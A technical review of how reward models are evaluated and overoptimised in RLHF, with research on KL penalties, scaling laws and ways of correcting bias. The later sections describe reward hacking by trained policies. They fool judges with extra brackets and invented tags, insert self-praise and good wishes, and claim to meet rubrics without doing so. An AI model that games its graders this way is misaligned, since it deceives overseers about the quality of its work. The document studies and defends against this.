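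Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy started from Tülu 3. Both starting models descend from the same pretrained Llama model and use the same tokenizer, so different post-training was apparently enough to cause the problem. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix it. Performance also fell when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers not to download a high-scoring reward model but to apply its recipe to a model from the same line as their policy. The study tested only one policy, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be with others.

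A second benchmark of the same kind adds little information about how well a reward model will work in PPO. Across the 17 models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.97 with the original RewardBench, and other benchmarks predicted PPO results as poorly as RewardBench 2 did. Personalised benchmarks are even weaker predictors. The rankings from Ma and colleagues' test had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the two older tests they compared it with did worse.

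It helps to grade a judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with several judges and compared the results with the judges' scores on HelpSteer3 data. Verdict accuracy correlated only 0.37 with policy quality, while a score that also required sound reasoning correlated 0.95. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation that could predict policy quality, but developers choosing between good judges usually face a similarly narrow range.

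### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them, which Razin and colleagues measure as reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)² over the policy's answers to a prompt

Suppose a policy writes four answers, and two scorers rate each one from 0 to 1. Scorer A orders all six pairs correctly, while Scorer B gets one pair wrong.

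| Answer, best first | Scorer A | Difference from mean | Scorer B | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | +0.015 | 0.90 | +0.425 |
| 2 | 0.52 | +0.005 | 0.40 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.005 | 0.50 | +0.025 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.015 | 0.10 | −0.375 |

An algorithm that subtracts the mean pushes the policy towards the best answer 28 times as hard with scorer B. Scorer A is more accurate, but its variance is 0.000125, compared with 0.082 for B. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit, which grows as the variance shrinks:

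minimum training time ∝ 1 ÷ (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by ten also raises the variance, so reward models need a common scale before comparison.

The team tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, with on-policy accuracies of 59% to 66%, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate but had the lowest variance, and the policy trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was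 negative, mostly because of the artificial sixth model.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its score the most, but that model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. Scorer A's narrow spread would do no harm in best-of-n sampling, because that needs only the top answer, which both scorers pick correctly.

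Standard GRPO weakens the effect because it divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the best answer would get an advantage of about +1.3 from scorer A and +1.5 from scorer B. *MMR1* (2025) argues that higher variance still guarantees more progress under GRPO, and Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO in practice. One likely reason is that dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges any random errors in scorer A's scores, such as errors of 0.02, as much as the real differences.

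Viswanathan and colleagues add that a spread of scores helps only if the answers differ in quality. They asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a question with several correct answers because of the doubles events. An early Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won. Jack Sock, who hadn't, got −18.8. They propose measuring two things separately:

- **discriminative ability:** how often a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than a set tolerance;
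- **specificity:** how often two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other.

With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model reached 83.3% on the first measure and 25% on the second. To reduce the problem, the researchers score each answer repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, which shows how uncertain the scores are. They then give the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. In training runs tested on maths and instruction following, these grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the original scores and often much better.

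Developers can draw eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts from their own policy and ask people to mark which ones are equally good. They should also count the prompts on which all eight scores are identical. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the share of prompts whose scores vary to measure how much of the data GRPO can learn from. Identical scores are most common with pass-or-fail rewards. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time on each prompt will get all eight answers right on about two-thirds of prompts. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends logging the share of prompts with identical scores from the first training step.

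### A small trial in training

Since benchmarks predict so little about how well a reward model will work in PPO, the final test should be a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates. Each run should use the same starting policy, prompts and algorithm as the planned training run, and a reference grader from another model family should score samples at regular intervals. If the reward model's scores rise and the reference grader's don't, the reward model is probably inaccurate on this policy's answers. If neither rises, the spread of the reward model's scores should be checked first.

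One run per candidate may be misleading because training results vary by chance. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trained an image-editing model three times with different random seeds. The average gain on one benchmark was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.06. In a setup like that, a difference of 0.05 between two reward models could easily be due to chance, while a difference of 0.3 would be convincing. A short trial also can't reveal exploits that the policy discovers only later, so the full run still needs monitoring.

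### Benchmarks for images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark first released in December 2025. It has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The judge sees every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
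|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

People agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the way the benchmark was built exaggerates their lead. Its first three tasks exclude pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, and then pairs on which human annotators disagreed. About half of the annotated pairs remained.

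Only the reasoning task resembles the main job of a reward model for a vision-language model, which is to score text about an image. In this task, the preferred answers have a correct result and sound reasoning, and the others lack at least one of these. When only one of the two answers contained an image, judges strongly favoured it. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the answer with the image was better, and 38.9% of the time when the text-only answer was better. On pairs of text-only answers, it scored 83.8%, compared with 55.1% for UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

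Judges also scored lower when comparing two outputs from the same model. In image generation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on such pairs and 79.7% on pairs from different models. The first figure is more relevant to GRPO, which always compares a policy's answers with one another. In the reasoning task, the gap was only about one point.

The benchmark predicted best-of-8 results well, with correlations above 0.8 on all four tasks. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's answers to EMMA, a test of reasoning about images, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the benchmark also predicts the results of reinforcement learning, which RewardBench 2 predicted much less well.

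A smaller model has since matched Gemini 3 Pro. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge that uses 3 billion parameters per token and averages 77.0%, up from 58.5% for the base model. Its 0.7-point lead over Gemini is about the size of the standard error.

Kumar and colleagues also describe a simple way to check whether a judge uses the image. They gave the untrained base model the correct images, then images from other questions, then a blank grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance with the wrong and blank images, as it should. If accuracy stays high without the correct image, the judge is relying on text clues, as the reward models trained on POVID and similar data did.

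Older image benchmarks remain useful for testing reward models on text answers. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) names three main ones: VL-RewardBench with 1,247 pairs, Multimodal RewardBench with 4,711 released pairs, and the 170-pair test from *MM-RLHF*. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) adds image and video tests with four answers per prompt. It reports that its 4-billion-parameter model has the best average among open models on six benchmarks.

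Developers should check these tests for overlap with their training data. Li and colleagues, who trained reward models on edited captions, found that 326 of the VL-RewardBench pairs also appear in RLAIF-V. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on those pairs, while models not trained on them scored 60% to 64%. The models trained on RLAIF-V had no advantage on the other 921 pairs.

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models that also handle audio, scores correlated with later performance at 0.94 on familiar kinds of data and 0.72 on unfamiliar ones. Judges sometimes misperceived an input, relied too heavily on one type of input, or failed to combine different types.

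### Inspecting what a reward model has learned

Accuracy tests reveal mistakes only on the examples they include. Another approach is to examine the hidden state from which a reward model computes its score. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an answer, such as whether it is harmful, from that hidden state. The reward model's weights stay fixed, so a successful probe means the hidden state already contained information about that property.

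*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On harmlessness, the probe for one 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 90.9% of the time, while the probe for UltraRM-13B was right 54.5% of the time. UltraRM would therefore be a poor choice for safety training, even though its average across the six properties was close to that of several other models. The paper reports that probe results correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO.

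Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes always chose the most common label. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no reward-model training, averaged 75.2%, compared with 79.6% for the best reward model built on a Llama of that size, so much of the information came from the base model. A probe also can't show that the reward model uses this information to compute a score.

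Probes require someone to choose the properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody has listed. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very large set:

hidden state ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

A sparse autoencoder's training loss adds its reconstruction error to a penalty on the strengths of the directions it uses, so most strengths are zero for any one answer. The directions with nonzero strengths often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a description of violence.

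*SAFER* (2025) applies this to a reward model. It runs preferred and rejected answers from a safety dataset through the model and finds the directions whose strengths differ most between the two groups. GPT-4o then rates how relevant each direction is to safety, and *SAFER* keeps those with the top rating of 5. These differences are only correlations, so developers can check whether a direction affects the score by setting its strength to zero.

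*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tool to build a reward model instead of inspecting one. It takes an ordinary language model and selects 128 directions that are active more often in preferred answers and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. A small network then scores an answer by its alignment with these 256 directions. It has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the alternatives. With 1,000 training examples, SparseRM was the most accurate of five methods on truthfulness and beat most of the others on safety. This suggests that a few hundred directions can hold most of the information needed for a narrow preference task, but it provides little evidence about open-ended chat.

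The trial run offers another way in, because its saved checkpoints record what the reward model taught. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, which turns those checkpoints into a list of objectives in plain language. At each round, the method:

1. finds prompts where the objectives listed so far explain the reward worst;
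2. shows a language model how the policy's answers to those prompts changed during training, and asks it to describe the trend;
3. adds the description that best explains the remaining reward, provided that several judges can apply it consistently and the trend is predictable.

With popular open reward models, Obj-Disco's lists of objectives captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one safety case, Obj-Disco found that the reward was also making the policy more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. It can only find objectives that a language model can notice and describe, and it misses behaviours that appear after the trial ends.

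## Limiting how far a model is optimised against the score

A reward model that passes every test still makes errors, and the damage they do depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting model. Developers therefore limit that distance, most often with the KL penalty.

### What the KL penalty leads to

Averaged over all of a policy's answers, the penalised reward becomes:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence of the policy from its starting model

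This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to study what training can achieve:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the same products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The starting model gives an honest answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 2. At β = 0.5, the products are 0.9 × e² = 6.65 and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, so the probability of the flattering answer rises to 0.45. At β = 0.2, it rises to 0.94. Multiplying every score by 2.5 would have the same effect as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2, so a value of β means little unless the scale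 of the scores is known.

Now suppose a reference grader gives the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 0. The reward model's average score rises from 1.10 at the start to 1.45 at β = 0.5 and 1.94 at β = 0.2, while the reference grader's average falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and then to 0.06.

The reward model overrates the flattering answer by 2 points, which multiplies that answer's weight by e^(2 ÷ β), or about 55 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the harm from a given error grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. A real training run moves the policy only part of the way to this solution, so the length of the run matters as well as β.

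### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the founding experiment on overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

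Two formulas fit the large model's score. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: large model's score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: large model's score = d × (a − b × log d)

The score is zero at the start. The constant a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. Both constants have different values for each method. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so reaching this peak means choosing among about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a ÷ b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5.

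Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b and a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, unlike making four passes through the same data. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

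Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so a KL limit chosen for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the large model's score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop moving away from the starting model sooner, much as ending the run early would have. This result may depend on the training settings used.

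### What later work confirms and revises

DPO and similar methods can also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve in KL divergence.

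Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one after repeating the experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers found the best n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The peak gain followed:

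peak gain ≈ constant + slope × √(log of the number of comparisons)

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises the square root by 0.38, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34, so each tenfold increase in labelling adds slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root (both explained about 99% of the variation), but the square root fitted the two larger proxies significantly better when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

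Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by at most about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing among up to ten times as many answers. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of fixed samples, but didn't train policies or use human labels.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the largest gain in score that any method could achieve:

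largest gain = β × (KL divergence from new to old + KL divergence from old to new)

"Old" is the starting model and "new" is the exact solution for that β. In the business-plan example at β = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × (0.41 + 0.29), or 0.35, which matches the rise from 1.10 to 1.45. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit at every distance, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. At the largest distances, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed model. The limit is on the score being optimised, so a method that gets closer to it will also exploit the reward model's errors more efficiently.

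Before training, a developer can use this calculation to estimate the quality that training would reach at a given β. The developer draws about 1,000 answers per prompt from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and a reference grader, and weights each answer by e^(reward model's score ÷ β). The estimate is the weighted average of the reference grader's scores. It becomes less reliable as β gets small, because a few high-scoring answers then receive most of the weight.

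### Why quality falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification of its causes to explain their curves. The simplest cause is random error. If a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then among answers with a given score:

expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

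If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so random error of this kind can't explain why quality fell in the experiment.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. A related problem arises when length and quality share a cause, such as the writer's knowledge, because making an answer longer doesn't add knowledge. A capable policy might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. They didn't expect this from 2022 models and warn that their formulas may not hold if it happens.

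Quality can also fall when extreme errors are too common. Suppose the frequency of errors of size x is proportional to e^(−x² ÷ 2) in one reward model and to 1 ÷ x³ in another. The second distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the frequency falls slowly as errors get larger. At β = 1, training multiplies each frequency by e^x. For an error of 20, the product is e^(−180) in the first model, practically zero, and about 61,000 in the second. The second policy therefore produces mostly the most overrated answers. Raising β to 10 only moves the problem to errors of around 200. If these errors are unrelated to quality, the policy ends up producing answers with enormous scores but ordinary quality, and any improvement from training is lost.

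*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites Kwa and colleagues (2024) among the papers showing that limits on the policy can fail. Real scores are finite, so a large enough β would always work, but the necessary value depends on rare errors that a few hundred test pairs are unlikely to include. Capping the scores protects more directly, because it limits the effect of any one error.

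### Errors that do little harm or even help

Not every error in a reward model damages the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, responds to different errors. In their simplest case, the push on an answer is:

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

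Training makes an answer less likely when its score is below the average, so giving a bad answer −0.5 instead of −1 usually does no harm. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect, because each answer's effect on training is multiplied by its probability.

An error in the reward model can even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 0.3, and the rest score −1. The average score is −0.44. The push on an answer is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, which gives 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.0144 for the best one. The mediocre answer soon dominates, the average approaches 0.8, and the best answer's advantage over the average shrinks to about 0.2. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang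 and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough. By the same reasoning, a bad answer with a middling score can delay training even if it never becomes the most likely answer.

The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. In tests with real language models, the researchers measured accuracy without counting ranking errors in which the worse answer scored below the policy's average. This usually made accuracy a better predictor of which reward model would train the best policy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

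Shang and colleagues' guarantee about improbable answers holds for a fixed training time, and the longer that time is, the rarer the wrongly scored answers have to be. It is compatible with the heavy-tail argument, which is about where training would eventually end up. A rare, badly overrated answer can therefore be harmless early in a run and dominate it later, which is a good reason to stop early.

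### Comparing the remedies

**Early stopping and the KL penalty.** Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint from just before quality falls. It adds almost no work beyond the reference grader's scoring, but it doesn't raise peak quality. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty doesn't either, but some limit still matters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimised quickly at a learning rate where training with the KL penalty stayed stable. Even at lower rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy did no better than its starting model. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

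**Reward shaping.** The variety bonus and partial credit are both examples of reward shaping. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught both. In some cases the reverse happened, and both schemes usually worked when the constraints were about equally hard. Developers should measure how often the starting model satisfies each constraint before choosing between the two schemes.

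**Gradient regularisation.** Exploits often depend on an exact trick, such as odd formatting that confuses a judge, so a small change to the policy can lose the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training away from such narrow peaks by penalising steepness:

objective = average score − γ × (length of the gradient)²

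The gradient is the rate at which the average score changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time with slightly shifted weights. In one setup, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the answers.

The table compares this method with the alternatives on Qwen2.5 policies. Reference resets keep the KL penalty but regularly replace its reference, the starting model, with the current policy. The first three rows give win rates against reference answers, and the last two give accuracy on school maths problems after training with a language-model judge.

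| Test and policy size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Chat, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Maths, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | not tested | 41.0% |
| Maths, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not tested | 67.8% |

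Without a limit, the policies learned to fool the maths judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger one lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The maths results are the firmer evidence because the answers are either right or wrong, while in the chat test GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers. The method helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model could also have a broad region of wrongly high scores, which the steepness penalty wouldn't avoid.

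**Ensembles.** Averaging several reward models cancels errors that they don't share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy's quality and what the models' long-run average would produce shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of models. The average of four models with independent errors therefore has about half the random error of one model. But if all of them overrate flattery by a point, their average does too, and at β = 0.2 that point still multiplies the flattering answer's weight by 148, however many models are averaged. Earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Models built from the same base are especially likely to share errors, so adding models built from different bases probably helps more than adding more from the same one.

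**Retraining on new answers.** Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. If Gao and colleagues' constants stay the same in every round, splitting a run into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final quality. In the earlier example, with b at 0.4 and d at 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a peak of 1.79. This estimate is optimistic, since the researchers don't expect the formula to hold for very short rounds.

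Retraining the reward model can also reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that ordinary training does not account for how the policy's answers will change the next reward model. The policy can then settle on answers the reward model overrates, and the data from those answers can leave the error in place. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a policy and its evaluator often come to share blind spots.

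Gauthier and colleagues' correction adds an estimate of the reward model's error to each answer's score. In its simplest form, the estimate is the change in the answer's score after the latest retraining:

correction = strength × (new score − previous score)

If retraining lowers an answer's score from 3.0 to 2.2, the reward model had probably been overrating it, so the correction lowers its reward further. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, a version of the correction adapted to preference pairs beat ordinary retraining in 54.6% of the comparisons that had a winner, but 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. Another version won 63.2%, but it consulted the source of the preference labels when choosing answers, which would be expensive if people supplied the labels.

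*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to score answers highly for containing apologies. It proposes feeding the policy's hidden states into the reward model so that its scores can adapt continuously as the policy changes.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Developers correct for length more often than for any other bias. They usually subtract a penalty for each token or remove the part of the score that length predicts. The 2024 study of DPO and similar methods found that a length correction changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but didn't reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

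Lamparth and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, so penalising one can push the policy towards the others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and this reward:

reward = score − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100

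They compared λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. As λ rose, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Without the length penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty probably discouraged expressions of doubt because they take up words. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to recall or work out a fact, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

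Published corrections can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues tested one that removes the predictable effect of length from finished scores. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four strongest models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. For three of them, the correlation was further from zero than before the correction. In one case, accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points in best-of-n sampling.

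The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it or gone too far, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the policy is initially likely to give, so two policies can respond differently to the same corrected scores. None of the 30 published works they reviewed had enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it or going too far.

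Developers should test each correction with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, on at least two starting policies from different model families. They should compare the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers with and without the correction. Other qualities may also change, so someone should read a sample of the new answers too.

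## Detecting and reducing exploitation of rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric in two ways. It can produce answers that the judge wrongly marks as meeting the criteria, or it can meet the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A better judge reduces the first problem but can't remove the second, so developers need to measure them separately. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to do this.

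### The exploitation rate

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B policies with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics.

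Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at this check but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, the rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter one.

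Part of the rise may come from ordinary judging errors rather than exploitation, because these errors make up more of the new credit as a policy runs out of criteria it can easily meet. But other measures also got worse. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. The team ran each setting only once.

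The panel also makes mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts' marking of answers about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved.

### Three common judging errors

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made. The table illustrates each kind of mistake with the same criterion from their rubrics. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

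| Judge's error | Share of cases | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Compares the two increases but doesn't mention dilution |
| Infers something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, without the cause |
| Matches the topic or a related idea, not the exact claim | 29.4% | Says that blood volume changes during pregnancy |

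The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of error was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Developers can therefore write test answers for these three types of error before training, whichever judge they plan to use.

### How policies find a judge's weaknesses

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time to an ordinary judge:

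training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, good wishes to the reader, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings.

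Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began earliest for features that already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced them along with the good content. Exploitation of good wishes in medical answers began at step 68, while exploitation of self-praise, which was initially more common in poor answers, began at about step 460 or later.

Self-praise also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus for self-praise and 36.1 after training with it. Some of the other exploiting policies scored about the same as before on Arena-Hard, so a general chat benchmark can miss the problem.

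The team also built an agent that reads training logs without seeing the bonus and compares early answers with late ones. Its better version detected exploitation in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps separately missed exploitation in three of the six, probably because a sentence of self-praise looks harmless until it appears in most answers. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

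### Answers that merely claim to meet the rubric

Policies can learn to praise their own answers without an artificial bonus for doing so. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger model that had seen each rubric and been told to maximise the score. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning on science questions, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy produced an answer stating that it had presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, while another policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

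By step 600, a keyword search found such claims in 75.2% of the first policy's answers. When the same judge rescored the flagged answers under instructions not to give credit for claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The original scores had also stopped being useful for training on 41.2% of prompts, where all eight answers received full marks.

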